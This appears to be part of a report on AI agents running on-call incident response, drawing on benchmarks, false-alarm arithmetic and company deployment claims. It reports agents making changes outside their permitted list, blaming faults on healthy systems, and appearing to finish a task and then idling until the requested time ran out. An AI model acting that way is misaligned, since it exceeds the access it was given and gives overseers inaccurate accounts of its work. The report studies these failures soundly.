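Every Incident-Arena run and every SREGym problem contained a fault, so these tests don't penalize an agent that always finds something to repair. In production, though, an agent should make no changes after most checks of a healthy service.

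Suppose an agent inspects a service every five minutes, which makes 105,120 checks a year, and 20 of those checks coincide with a real incident. If K is the number of checks with an incident, H the number without one, s the share of incidents it recognises and f the share of healthy checks in which it wrongly reports a fault, then the share of its alarms that are real is

sK / (sK + fH)

The table assumes that the agent recognises every incident (s = 1).

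| False alarms per healthy check | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,255 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1,051 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 105 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 66% |

An agent that correctly judges 99% of healthy checks would still raise about three false alarms a day, and 98% of its alarms would be false. An on-call engineer would lose sleep and eventually start ignoring the agent. If nobody is on call, the agent acts on its mistakes. Even with only 105 false alarms a year, if each led to a needless repair and one repair in 50 caused an eight-hour outage, the agent would add about 1,000 minutes of downtime a year, nearly twice what a 99.9% uptime target allows.

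Fu and colleagues describe one benchmark, ORCA-bench, that does include healthy systems. It uses recorded data, and 195 of its 1,079 tasks contain no fault. The weakest model tested invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports, but this is not a false-alarm rate, because Fu and colleagues do not say that it refers to the healthy cases. The 195 cases are also too few to show that an agent's false-alarm rate is low enough. Even if an agent got all of them right, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate was below about 1.5%, which would still permit some 1,600 false alarms a year in the example.

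This is one of the easier gaps to fill. A company could let the agent inspect its live service without permission to change anything. At one check every five minutes, collecting the 2,995 error-free checks needed to show an error rate below 0.1% would take under eleven days. Consecutive checks resemble each other, so a longer trial that covered busy periods and software releases would be more convincing. Grid operators and hospitals could do the same, since the agent would only be reading data.

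Operators can also avoid most of the problem by starting the agent only when ordinary monitoring raises an alert, so that it sees far fewer cases in which nothing is wrong. Some alerts will be false, so the agent still has to be able to conclude that no action is needed.

### What a single incident leaves out

The rarest failures seldom get into a benchmark, because designers can inject only the faults they think of. Long failures are missing too. The DynamoDB outage and its after-effects lasted more than 14 hours, but no agent in these tests was given more than an hour. Real incidents make a benchmark more realistic, and *DiagDBench* (2026), a database benchmark with 454 test cases, reproduces some of its faults from companies' diagnosis records.

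The tests also give the agent most of the information it needs. Fu and colleagues included a task only if a scripted repair passed it, and the agent had access to the relevant metrics and controls from the start. An engineer in a company may need information that often isn't in any log, such as that a sale begins at midnight, that another team is halfway through moving a database, or that one customer's unusual traffic is normal.

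Lack of access can be the larger obstacle in practice. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) follows Claude Code through eight real database incidents in a message-sending system at a large technology company. Missing access to production evidence held the agent back in all eight. In four, it had also made a reasoning error, which it corrected only after receiving evidence it could not get itself. Each wrong guess led to another round of deploying a change. Eight incidents at one company are a small sample, but they suggest that laboratory scores could be too high because they don't reflect limits on access, which have little to do with the model. A company could fix this by granting more access, but that would give the agent more ways to do damage.

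Finally, researchers reset the system after every run. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this hides overlapping faults and accumulated mistakes. In Incident-Arena, agents made a change outside the permitted list in about 15% of runs, and those changes disappeared with the test system. Without resets, an agent that handled 20 incidents a year at the same rate would leave behind about three such changes, any of which could contribute to a later failure.

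## Experiments in which an agent runs a system continuously

SRE-Marathon, a benchmark that Tian and colleagues released in September 2026, leaves the system running while new faults arrive. Nobody resets the system between incidents or tells the agent that something is wrong, so the agent has to detect problems from alerts, as an on-call engineer would. Of the published tests, this one seems closest to operations coverage, although a run lasts only about 90 minutes.

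### How a run works

Each run uses one of three demonstration applications: two online shops, with 11 and 20 components, or a train-booking site with 41. Simulated customers use the application throughout. A scheduler injects about 60 faults in the first hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, and none in the next 30 minutes. It removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, whether or not the agent has dealt with it. On average, about six faults are active at once, with a peak of 11.

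The scheduler picks faults from a catalogue of 700, in proportions that follow a study of severe incidents at a large cloud service. Some faults are plausible software changes that pass the component's own tests. In one, a new limit on the length of shopping-cart identifiers is too low, so the shop rejects carts it used to accept.

The benchmark starts the agent every 120 seconds, or 45 times in a 90-minute run. Each time, the agent sees every alert since the start of the run and has 110 seconds to work. It runs as a new process each time, but its files persist, so it can leave notes for itself. The agent has 19 tools for reading data, reporting incidents and changing the system, and a separate control layer blocks forbidden actions such as reading passwords.

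### Working out the score

For each fault, the agent has to complete three stages. Correlation means grouping the fault's alerts into an incident. Localisation means naming the faulty component and the exact item at fault, such as a setting or a piece of code. Repair means restoring the component before the scheduler removes the fault. The score for a run is

Marathon-Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/F) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

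where F is the number of faults and the sum runs over all of them. For each fault, a, b and c are 1 if the agent correlated, located and repaired it, and 0 otherwise. If the agent attempts a forbidden action, d is 1 and the score is halved. No agent did.

The best method was Keep-agent, which combines Keep, an open-source program that groups alerts by fixed rules, with one language model call each time the agent wakes. With Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, it correlated 77.5% of faults, located 49.1% and repaired 1.7%. Its score was 41.3, below the plain average of 42.8, because the formula gives no credit for locating a fault that the agent did not correlate, or for repairing one without completing both earlier stages.

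Keep-agent took only one fault through all three stages, out of 57 in one of its three runs, which averages to 0.006 across the runs. The published score then implies that it both correlated and located about 45.8% of faults:

100 × (0.775 + 0.458 + 0.006) / 3 = 41.3

The agent located about another 3.3% of faults without correlating them, and its repairs of about 1.1% of faults earned no points. Complete repairs contributed 0.2 of the 41.3 points, so the score is a very poor measure of how often service was restored.

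### Results

Tian and colleagues compared ten methods. Nine of them use a language model, and the team ran each of those with both Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows results from the better-scoring model for each. The fifth column gives failed and slow customer requests as a percentage of those in a run where nobody intervened, so a figure above 100% means customers were worse off.

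| Method and model | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Harm to customers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92.1% | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111.0% | 33.5 |
| COCA, Luna | 63.4% | 25.3% | 1.1% | 87.6% | 28.0 |
| ORBIT, Luna | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 98.6% | 25.9 |
| ReAct, Kimi | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 86.9% | 25.4 |
| RAG, Kimi | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 150.5% | 23.5 |
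| OpsMem, Luna | 61.3% | 3.4% | 0% | 77.4% | 21.0 |
| Codex, Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 85.6% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 80.7% | 14.3 |
| OpenSRE, Luna | 22.2% | 3.4% | 0% | 92.5% | 8.3 |

Runbook, a script that uses no language model, came second. It looks up each alert in a fixed table and restarts the component, rolls it back or adds capacity. It beat 17 of the 18 combinations of agent and model, including Keep-agent with Luna, which scored 31.3. It also had the highest repair rate of any method, repairing 2.4% of faults while they were active.

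Keep-agent's lead probably comes more from its fixed rules than from its model. RAG uses the same model, prompt and data but has the model group the alerts. Replacing that step with Keep's rules raised the score from 23.5 to 41.3 with Kimi and from 8.2 to 31.3 with Luna. An operator could easily do the same, since most companies already have software that groups alerts.

Some runs left customers worse off than if nobody had intervened. With Kimi, harm to customers was 124% to 151% of the no-action level for RAG, COCA, Codex and OpsMem. Chance may explain part of this, because Tian and colleagues compared each run with a single recording of the system left alone. OpsMem also made only five changes in its three Kimi runs, and with Luna it repaired nothing yet had the lowest harm of any method. RAG's result is harder to attribute to chance, because nearly half of its 68 changes were to components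 that had no fault at the time.

As faults accumulated, the agents wrote many more reports but made few changes. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, went from 3.9 to 35.5 reports per waking, while its reads rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. ORBIT never changed the system but reached 152 reports per waking, partly because it publishes a status for every open incident each time it wakes. No method averaged more than 5.3 attempted changes per waking in any ten-minute period. ReAct's changes usually targeted the right component but applied the wrong remedy, and 44 of its 46 changes were aimed at faults that nobody ever repaired.

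### Two bad image tags

Tian and colleagues describe two runs in which agents faced a release with the wrong image tag. An image is a packaged version of a program, and its tag identifies the version to run. If the tag is wrong, new copies of the program cannot start, and the fix is to roll back to the previous version.

In the first, the fault hit one shop's checkout component at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent grouped the alerts, identified the component and the cause, and rolled back at minute 65. The component was healthy by minute 70 and stayed so until the scheduler removed the fault at minute 72.

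In the second, Claude Code also identified the right component, but it first tried two settings changes that had no effect and a third change that the control layer rejected. It began the rollback at minute 52, and the scheduler removed the fault at minute 54, so the repair earned no credit. Keep-agent's rollback had taken about five minutes to work. Claude Code's would probably have restored service too if the fault had lasted, so in a real outage the three failed attempts would have added several minutes of downtime.

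### How far the results carry to real operations

Faults in SRE-Marathon disappear after 4 to 12 minutes, unlike most real faults, and this deadline alone could account for many of the failed repairs. Most of the benchmark's alerts fire only after a problem has lasted a minute, so an agent may not see an alert until two minutes after the fault begins. If the fault lasts four minutes, the agent then has one or two wakings in which to act. In the single-incident trials of Fu and colleagues, agents took a median of 3.3 minutes to reach their first correct action, nearly twice as long as a whole waking in SRE-Marathon.

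The load was also extreme. Each run had 60 faults in an hour, as many as the service in the earlier calculations, with 20 incidents a year, would have in three years. Tian and colleagues intended this as a stress test, not a typical hour. They also kept each run under $8, or about 13 cents per fault, far less than any model's average cost for one incident in Incident-Arena. To do so, they chose affordable models although stronger ones were available. A company with 20 incidents a year could afford to spend far more on each.

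ReAct did much better when Tian and colleagues reduced the load. In these shorter runs, they injected five or ten faults and left each one in place until the run ended.

| Faults per run | Runs | Correlated | Repaired | All three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 72.8% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 3 | 69.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 25.4 |

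ReAct repaired 15 of the 30 faults in the five-fault runs but took only five through every stage. The 15 repairs matter more to customers, because an outage ends when service returns, even if the agent has named the wrong cause. The comparison does not isolate the effect of load, because the short runs also differed in hardware, software release, fault schedule, time between wakings and fault lifetimes. Extra time did not solve everything. With ten faults, the most common outcome was a change that failed to repair the fault.

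Small differences between methods mean little, because each method had only one run per application, and ReAct's score on the same shop application was 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 under three different fault schedules. Exact matching lowers the localisation scores, because a correct diagnosis scores zero if its wording differs from the expected answer. But the applications are public, so the models could have seen their code in training, which may raise scores.

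Some faults may be too mild to trigger any alert, as happened in a pilot run. The agent would have to find such a fault by searching the data unprompted, and it cannot add an alert rule to catch the next one. On-call engineers routinely add such rules after a missed failure, so the benchmark leaves out one way an agent could improve its own coverage.

Overlapping incidents are at least as important outside cloud computing. A storm can bring down many power lines at once and fill an emergency call centre's queue within minutes. The downtime formula used earlier assumes one success rate for every incident, but these results suggest that the rate falls when incidents overlap, which is when the stakes are highest. SRE-Marathon is a poor guide to how an agent would set priorities in a storm, because its score gives every fault equal weight and so would not reward an agent for restoring a hospital's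 power before a street light's.

### What the agent remembers

An agent that wakes every two minutes depends on what it kept from earlier wakings. If its 110 seconds run out just after it rolls back a component, and nothing has recorded the rollback, the next process may repeat it or treat its effects as a new fault. ORBIT therefore keeps a log of its actions outside the model, along with an agenda and a list of lessons. Codex continues a single conversation through the whole run, while Claude Code starts fresh each time and reads notes it wrote earlier. ReAct keeps only the incidents it has opened.

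Agents with more elaborate memory did not clearly perform better. With Kimi, ReAct outscored Codex and Claude Code, and ORBIT tied with ReAct without repairing anything. These agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of memory. Ninety minutes is also too short to test memory properly, since an agent running at the same pace for a year would wake 262,800 times.

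Over such a period an agent has to discard or summarise most of its history, and it may discard something it still needs. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) distinguishes failing to find a fact in a long text from losing earlier reasoning because software has pruned it. In the second case, an agent monitoring a system could keep the note "traffic moved to the second site" but lose the reason, then move the traffic back while the first site is still broken.

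*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) cites a production agent that worked reliably for weeks and then got worse after its memory was condensed, and says researchers rarely measure the effect of such events. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds a related gap in testing. Even tests in which an agent's earlier experience affects its later choices reset its identity and permissions between tasks. An operator could reduce the risk from condensed memory by keeping open incidents and past changes in an ordinary database, as Keep-agent does with its incidents, so that these records don't exist only in the model's summary.

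### Task length and length of watch

The best-known measure of how long AI systems can work comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can monitor a system for 16 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the model might have worked for only a few hours. Values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

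The time horizon measures how hard a task is. *Task-Completion Time Horizons* gives the example of 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, which count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, a year with 20 unrelated one-hour incidents is a one-hour task done 20 times, and the horizon doesn't measure the long waits between incidents.

Monitoring a system becomes a long task in METR's sense when incidents are connected. For example, if a workaround on Monday causes an outage on Thursday, the agent has to know what it did on Monday. METR similarly describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging in which each fix reveals problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. But METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, so a long time horizon on them is only weak evidence that an agent could follow connected incidents across days of alerts.

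The 50% success rate is another obstacle, because an agent that failed half its incidents would be useless without somebody to call. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. The same author notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because reliability is critical and results are hard to check. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, warns that the people who set the task times had much less background knowledge than ordinary employees. An on-call engineer who knows the system might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

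For unattended operations, the number of changes an agent makes to the live system may be a better measure of risk than hours or steps, since a long period in which little happens gives an agent few chances to do damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run with 98 agent actions in 22 minutes, of which only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

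### Tests of watching and waiting

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) directly tests agents' ability to wait. Each of its 100 tasks asks an agent to watch something on a simulated website, such as an inbox or a share price, and respond when an event occurs. In 20 of the tasks the event never occurs, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when time runs out.

In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 monitored a page using one of two tools. The first let it sleep for a chosen time and then look again. The second compared the page with its earlier contents every second and called the model only when something new appeared. In ten-minute tests where nothing happened, GPT-5.4 kept watching 70% of the time with the first tool and 95% with the second. With the first, it sometimes reported that the event had not occurred and stopped.

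Stretching the tasks to 40 minutes lowered overall success from 75% to 69% with the page-comparison tool and from 68% to 56% with the sleep tool. The median cost was $0.48 with the page-comparison tool and $4.65 with the sleep tool. At those rates, watching one page for a year would cost about $6,300 or $61,000, which is another reason, besides false alarms, to leave the watching to ordinary monitoring. Forty minutes is still very short compared with the weeks that may pass between serious events in a control room.

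An agent can also stop early even when told how long to work. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents 222 tasks with requested durations from about a minute to 60 hours, though only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 stopped early on 89% of the longest requests, typically after 30% of the requested time. GPT-6 Astra finished 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, but in 14 of the 158 runs the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. These agents had a task to complete, so stopping was often reasonable. But if an agent monitoring a system decides it has finished, the system is left uncovered until an outside timer restarts the agent.

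How often an agent wakes limits how quickly it can respond to a fault. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes OpenClaw, a program for running agents permanently, which wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default. If a fault started at a random moment, an average of 15 minutes would pass before the agent looked, almost all of the 17 minutes that the worked example for a 99.99% target allows for an incident. OpenClaw also sends no message when the agent finds nothing wrong, so a person who hears nothing can't tell whether the system is healthy or the agent has stopped.

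Agents that check a system during a quiet period may report faults that do not exist. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) gave three agents false reports of network faults when the network was healthy. The agents blamed a fault in 11%, 16% and 24% of the runs in which they gave an answer. They correctly disproved the reported symptom, but kept searching until they found a harmless condition to blame. The agent with the most diagnostic help did worst. A false report is more likely to lead to this mistake than a routine check is, so the rates may be lower when no one has reported a fault.

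### Weeks of operation

No one seems to have published a controlled experiment in which an agent kept a live system running for weeks, with real quiet periods between incidents. *Nexus* (2026) found that two agents could still accept new work after two idle hours, but the result comes from four executions, and the software around the agents kept running its usual health checks.

The nearest case comes from a biology laboratory. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026) describes a $45 to $75 camera system that photographs fruit flies every ten minutes. Claude Code runs on the system's small computer, checks once a day that everything is working and repairs what it can. One run lasted 26 days and produced about 3,580 pictures, roughly 96% of the possible total. The agent was logged out for 11 of those days, but a simple script that runs without the agent kept taking pictures.

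An earlier version had no such protection. Unrelated work on a dashboard stopped the camera, and the laboratory lost 51 hours of pictures before anyone noticed. Sadler and colleagues then added a separate service that messages a researcher's phone when the computer stops checking in. Researchers can now tell an agent that has stopped from a healthy system, but only if someone receives the message. The team did not run the camera without an agent for comparison, so the 26 days are better evidence for the script than for the agent.

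A cloud company could run the missing experiment on copies of a small service. At 20 incidents a year, each copy would have about 1.5 in four weeks, so the company would need about 195 copies to collect the 299 incidents needed to support a claim of 99% success. Injecting faults more often would reduce the number of copies needed, but it would shorten the quiet periods that the test was meant to include.

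## Reports from organisations that have put agents on call

Some companies have already put agents on call for live services. Their reports cover real faults over months of operation, which no benchmark does. But most of the figures come from companies describing their own products, and few of these companies say how often the agent was wrong.

### What researchers have documented

The audit by Zhao and colleagues covers 22 systems, of which 14 give advice, six investigate, and only two, Nissist and STRATUS, can change a live system. Neither of those two has results from a controlled comparison in production. Google's AI Operator carries out critical operations after a person approves them, but none of the 22 systems works this way.

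Twelve of the systems have evidence from a deployment or a user study, mostly about advice or investigation. SCELM, which assesses software changes, has an eleven-month operating record. RCAgent investigates incidents in a workflow at Alibaba Cloud. LLexus guides engineers through an incident using the company's own procedures, and a person is responsible for every change. Zhao and colleagues explain that there is less evidence about agents with more authority because testing an agent's actions in production exposes the service to the mistakes the test is meant to measure. Narya, the older system without a language model, could take so few actions that its developers could run nine experiments in production.

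Zhao and colleagues included papers and preprints that evaluate a method or describe an industrial system in enough detail. They excluded marketing claims and anything outside the operation of computing services. The audit therefore misses most commercial products, companies that use an agent without publishing a study, and any agents in power grids or hospitals. Although the search ran until August 2026, only one of the 22 systems dates from that year, so nearly all predate the models that did best in Incident-Arena. The audit is a good guide to what researchers have demonstrated, but it can't show how many companies let agents act alone.

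### Google's results

Google has published the most careful field measurement. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report an A/B test of Incident Hypothesis, the tool that suggests a likely cause to the on-call engineer. Incidents handled with the tool took 10% less time to mitigate, on average, than incidents handled without it over the same period.

Few companies could repeat this test. If the standard deviation of mitigation times is about equal to their average, reliably detecting a 10% cut takes roughly 1,600 incidents with the tool and 1,600 without. A service with 20 incidents a year would need nearly 160 years to reach that total. Google's size also partly answers Davidovič's objection to average mitigation times, although Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not give the number of incidents or a margin of error.

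Google's Investigation Dashboards had a larger effect. When an incident begins, they run automated checks from a library of more than a hundred written by product teams and show the relevant evidence on one screen. The average time to mitigate fell by about 44% for the incidents they support. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not mention an A/B test for this figure, and the supported incidents are probably the more familiar ones, because someone must already have written a check for them.

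Both tools leave the decision to act with the engineer, but they could provide much of the benefit people expect from autonomous agents. In the earlier example, a 44% cut would reduce annual downtime with an engineer working alone from 1,200 minutes to 672, or 99.87% availability. An agent that acts first and escalates every failure would reach 99.89%. A company that mainly wants less downtime might therefore do nearly as well with a good assistant, without the risk of an agent making a bad change, though it would still need the same number of engineers on call.

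Google's AI Operator responds first to an alert. It investigates several possible causes in parallel and chooses a mitigation, but carries it out alone only for minor incidents. It then waits for a set period and investigates again if the alert has not cleared. Google has run it on thousands of incidents.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not publish the share of these incidents that AI Operator resolved, the share it escalated or how often it made an incident worse. They also do not define "minor", so nobody outside Google can tell whether the agent acts alone on most incidents or on a handful of routine ones. Google must have much of this information, because it tests its agents every night on recent incidents and counts a mitigation as correct only if every detail, including the program version, matches an expert-verified answer. The white paper illustrates one failure, in which AI Operator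 misdiagnosed an incident and did not fix it. Another model then wrote a critique and filed a bug report. Three thousand varied incidents without a failure would support a claim of 99.9% success, but Google makes no such claim.

Google also uses a model to find outages that its monitoring misses. Detectr reads complaints on social media, in support tickets and on product forums, and groups them into reports of probable outages. For many outages, it was the main way the responsible team found out, and Google estimates that it has spared customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total. Finding these outages may matter as much for night coverage as better repairs do. But Detectr needs many people who complain in writing, so it suits a service like YouTube but not a pumping station.

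### Two accounts from Anthropic

Palcuie's team can use Claude without limit and sits close to the researchers who build it. These are about the most favourable conditions an on-call agent could have, yet Claude does not run the team's on-call rota. When Palcuie gave his talk, the team was hiring engineers in London, Dublin and the United States, and he offered this as proof that a language model could not yet be on call.

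Palcuie divides incident response into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. He rates Claude as superhuman at observing but doesn't trust it to orient, which means working out what the observations mean. He finds its ability to decide and act hard to judge.

Palcuie's main example of good observation is the fraud that Claude uncovered on New Year's Eve. He had written Claude a guide to how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and the company had another that explained its data. With these, Claude could trace the problem into an area that another team handled. In a second incident, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and had no on-call training pointed Claude at the logs. Claude found the failing line of code before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of the logs.

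Palcuie's example of poor orientation is the lost cache, which Claude kept misdiagnosing as a shortage of servers. He can fix that particular case by adding a correction to Claude's standing instructions, but he expects Claude to keep confusing correlation with cause in "the other 99 situations". For unattended work, this is worse than the original mistake, because nobody would be there to notice new mistakes and correct them. He is more relaxed about actions that are easy to undo. If Claude identifies a recent release as a possible cause and rolling back is simple, he would roll back and see whether the errors stop.

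Another Anthropic team, which runs the company's continuous integration systems for testing programmers' changes before release, has given Claude a larger role. An engineer on the team writes in Anthropic's *Claude on call* that Claude reads every alert and decides whether it can wait until morning or should wake the person on call. When a colleague reported late one evening that about 44 tests were not running, Claude found that they had disappeared after a setting changed that morning and judged the change safe to reverse. The colleague reversed it, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the fix had worked.

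In this arrangement, people still make most of the repairs. Claude usually drafts a code change, and the on-call engineer reviews and releases it. The exception is a separate agent that runs with the engineer's permissions, introduces new features gradually, and automatically expands or withdraws them based on what it observes.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A fault in the test systems delays Anthropic's own programmers, while a fault in the systems Palcuie looks after cuts off paying customers, so the first team can tolerate more mistakes. *Claude on call* also advertises the product it describes, and Palcuie speaks much more frankly about failures.

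Claude's most important permission in the test systems is to let an alert wait. This requires no write access, but if Claude wrongly holds an alert back, the fault continues until somebody comes to work, as it would after a silent failure. Anthropic does not report how many alerts Claude held back that should have woken someone. It reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. That is probably fine for test systems, but the worked example for a 99.99% target allows only 17 minutes for the whole incident.

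The two teams also treat Claude's written record differently. Palcuie finds that Claude's postmortems read well but settle too quickly on one cause and omit history that only the staff know. His team has Claude mark whatever it is unsure of, and a postmortem becomes official only after a person has dealt with every mark. He warns that feeding unchecked postmortems back to the model would compound its errors. The agent for the test systems automatically adds to its own file of lessons and reads that file at the start of every investigation. The engineer keeps the agent's other instructions under version control, so colleagues can at least see and correct them. Without colleagues around, the agent could keep relying on a wrong lesson for months.

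### The case for letting agents act alone

Despite his doubts, Palcuie hopes that the companies selling operations agents succeed. He describes on-call work as a tax on people whose systems need looking after. If an agent could handle obvious rollbacks, engineers could spend their time preventing whole classes of failure, although he worries about the skills they might lose.

ResolveAI, which launched an agent called Primary On-call in November 2026, argues that no engineering team can keep up with how fast new code now reaches production. It says general models lack knowledge of a company's systems and could not have learned about them from the internet. Companies keep their incidents private, engineers rarely write down the causes, and much of the evidence disappears within weeks. ResolveAI therefore trained its own model, SRE-1, to investigate production alerts, using only data from before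 each alert fired.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that techniques such as specially trained models and very long prompts made up for the weaknesses of earlier agents. They argue that these techniques do not scale as general models improve and can work against those models.

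ResolveAI's own results partly support Cognition. On 49 difficult production cases, training raised SRE-1's success rate for a single investigation from 6.9% to 38.8%. ResolveAI had to combine five investigations to match the strongest general model it tested, though the five together still cost less. On this evidence, specialised training makes an investigation cheaper but not more accurate than the best general model. ResolveAI's full product solved about twice as many of 178 production alerts as general coding agents did, so the tools around the model may matter more than the model.

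The technology consultancy Thoughtworks makes the broadest argument, for what it calls "no-human operations". It says that for about forty years operations staff have worked directly on the systems that generate their tasks, and that they are now starting to run a second system that does this work for them. The software takes in and triages each request or alert, then either repairs the fault or escalates it. Staff set the limits, supply background knowledge and judge whether the software is behaving as intended, but no longer handle individual tickets. In September, Thoughtworks decided to move triage from language models to cheaper "decision models" that only classify and choose. It expects the change to create more jobs than it eliminates.

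Other companies make narrower claims. In TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, Komodor's co-founder Itiel Shwartz says the company's agent solves about 30% of cases on its own and only notifies a person. The article lists rollbacks, restarts and adding capacity as typical routine work. Middleware (2026), which sells monitoring software, says its agent resolves more than 80% of customers' production issues automatically. The figures in the table are the companies' own, and none comes from an independent test.

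| Product | Company's figure | Human fallback |
|---|---|---|
| ResolveAI Primary On-call | Up to 80% of pages handled without escalation | Engineers take the rest |
| The same, in testing at Salesforce | More than 70% of paging alerts closed | Salesforce's engineers |
| Devin Oncall at AngelList, in Rachleff and colleagues | 50% of incidents handled alone | AngelList's engineers |
| Komodor, in TechTarget | About 30% of cases solved alone | A person, if the agent's confidence is too low |
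| Middleware OpsAI | More than 80% of issues resolved | In one of its two modes, people decide whether to apply each fix |
| Thoughtworks no-human operations | None published | People take escalated cases |

So "no-human operations" still has human fallback. Thoughtworks names the decision about when to involve people as the main risk of its final stage. ResolveAI advertises a product that "holds the pager", but it also needs engineers for incidents the product can't close. The company has had people on its own rota too. In *We put Nick Jonas on-call*, Jonas describes his week on call with ResolveAI's product. He designs user interfaces and had only ever watched incidents from a distance. If someone with so little incident experience can do the job with the agent's help, a company could choose its human fallback from many more people. That might ease the staffing problem, but the company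 would still need a rota.

### How to read the percentages

An agent can handle 80% of pages and still be poor at repairs. Suppose that 70 of every 100 pages need no action. If the agent closes all 70 and repairs 10 of the 30 real faults, it has handled 80% of pages without waking anyone but repaired only a third of the faults. Closing needless pages helps tired engineers, but it does very little to restore service.

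The count of closed alerts may also include some that the agent closed by mistake. In the example with 20 incidents a year, suppose the agent closes 16 and escalates four. If one of the 16 (about 6%) is closed wrongly and lasts until morning, total downtime is 870 minutes, compared with 1,200 for the engineer alone. If two are (about 12%), downtime rises to 1,340 minutes, which is worse than having no agent. The agent breaks even with the engineer when it is wrong about 11% of the time. ResolveAI reports root-cause accuracy of "up to 95%", which would be well within that limit, but this is a best case and the company gives no typical figure.

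An agent that resolves fewer incidents has to be much better at recognising its failures. If it resolves 30%, as Komodor says its agent does, it must escalate about 95% of the rest to do as well as the engineer alone. Komodor's agent escalates when its confidence is too low, so reaching that rate depends largely on whether its confidence is justified. Shwartz says the company spent time validating its models before letting them act, which he thinks many developers neglect. He also says models start to make things up when they get too much data, which is a problem for an agent that has to search through logs.

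Even an agent with a perfect benchmark score can need people to handle some incidents. Rachleff and colleagues report that Devin Oncall diagnosed and repaired every problem in their own test on SREGym. The best agent in Clark and colleagues' tests, which used models from early 2026, did both in 60.7% of runs. However, Rachleff and colleagues' chart is labelled "SREGym-Lite", a lighter version that may be easier than the full benchmark. At AngelList, Devin handled only half of the incidents alone, though AngelList may not allow it to act on every incident.

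ResolveAI sensibly starts its agent in a trial, which engineers call a dark launch. The agent works on every page and records what it would have done, while the usual engineers respond as before and later grade its decisions. It takes over an alert rule only once its record on that rule is good enough. After a few weeks of such a trial at Salesforce, one of the company's architects reported that the agent had closed more than 70% of paging alerts with "high accuracy", but he gave no figure for the accuracy. Salesforce has not published how often its engineers disagreed with the agent, which is the largest gap in these reports.

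This method works quickly only for alerts that fire often. Demonstrating 99% accuracy to the standard of proof used earlier takes 299 correct decisions in a row. A rule that fires every night would reach that number in about ten months, but one that fires once a month would take about 25 years. The agent could take over the frequent nuisance alerts fairly soon, but people would have to handle the rare ones for as long as the company required the same proof. They would therefore have to stay on the night rota, even if they were seldom woken.

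ResolveAI also leaves the customer's existing paging timeouts in place, so the old system can call a person if the agent does not respond. This protects against an agent that is down or stuck, but not against one that responds promptly and wrongly closes the alert.

In May, ResolveAI, then written Resolve AI (2026), described agents that examined each alert, typically within five minutes, before an engineer became involved. Six months later it was selling an agent that could work without involving an engineer at all. The lack of published error rates matters more after this change, because there may be no engineer to reject a wrong analysis.

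### Companies that keep people in charge

Krafton, the South Korean company behind the game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, would like autonomous incident response one day but considers it too dangerous for now. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* quotes Krafton engineer Junghun Kim, who says that AI can still misjudge an incident and that a critical action may be hard to roll back. Krafton uses agents to search for causes, draft postmortems and document handoffs, and leaves the response to people.

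Krafton had fewer incidents under this policy and handled them faster. It had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in 2026 up to early June. The average time to detect an incident fell from 8.8 minutes to 1.6, and the average repair time fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. Kim credits the company's response system, which records who owns each piece of code and how serious each incident is, and says the result was not "some sort of AI magic". Krafton also used AI for some of the work, so its figures cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from that of the response system.

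These results are a reason to be careful with other companies' claims. Krafton's repair time fell by 81%, nearly twice the reduction that Google reports for its dashboards. If Krafton had bought an autonomous agent in 2024 and done everything else the same, the agent would have appeared responsible for the entire gain in a before-and-after comparison. ResolveAI's customers report a tenfold improvement in time to resolution, but ResolveAI does not describe a comparison group. Before using an agent, a company has to tidy up its alerts, procedures and records of ownership, which may shorten incidents by itself.

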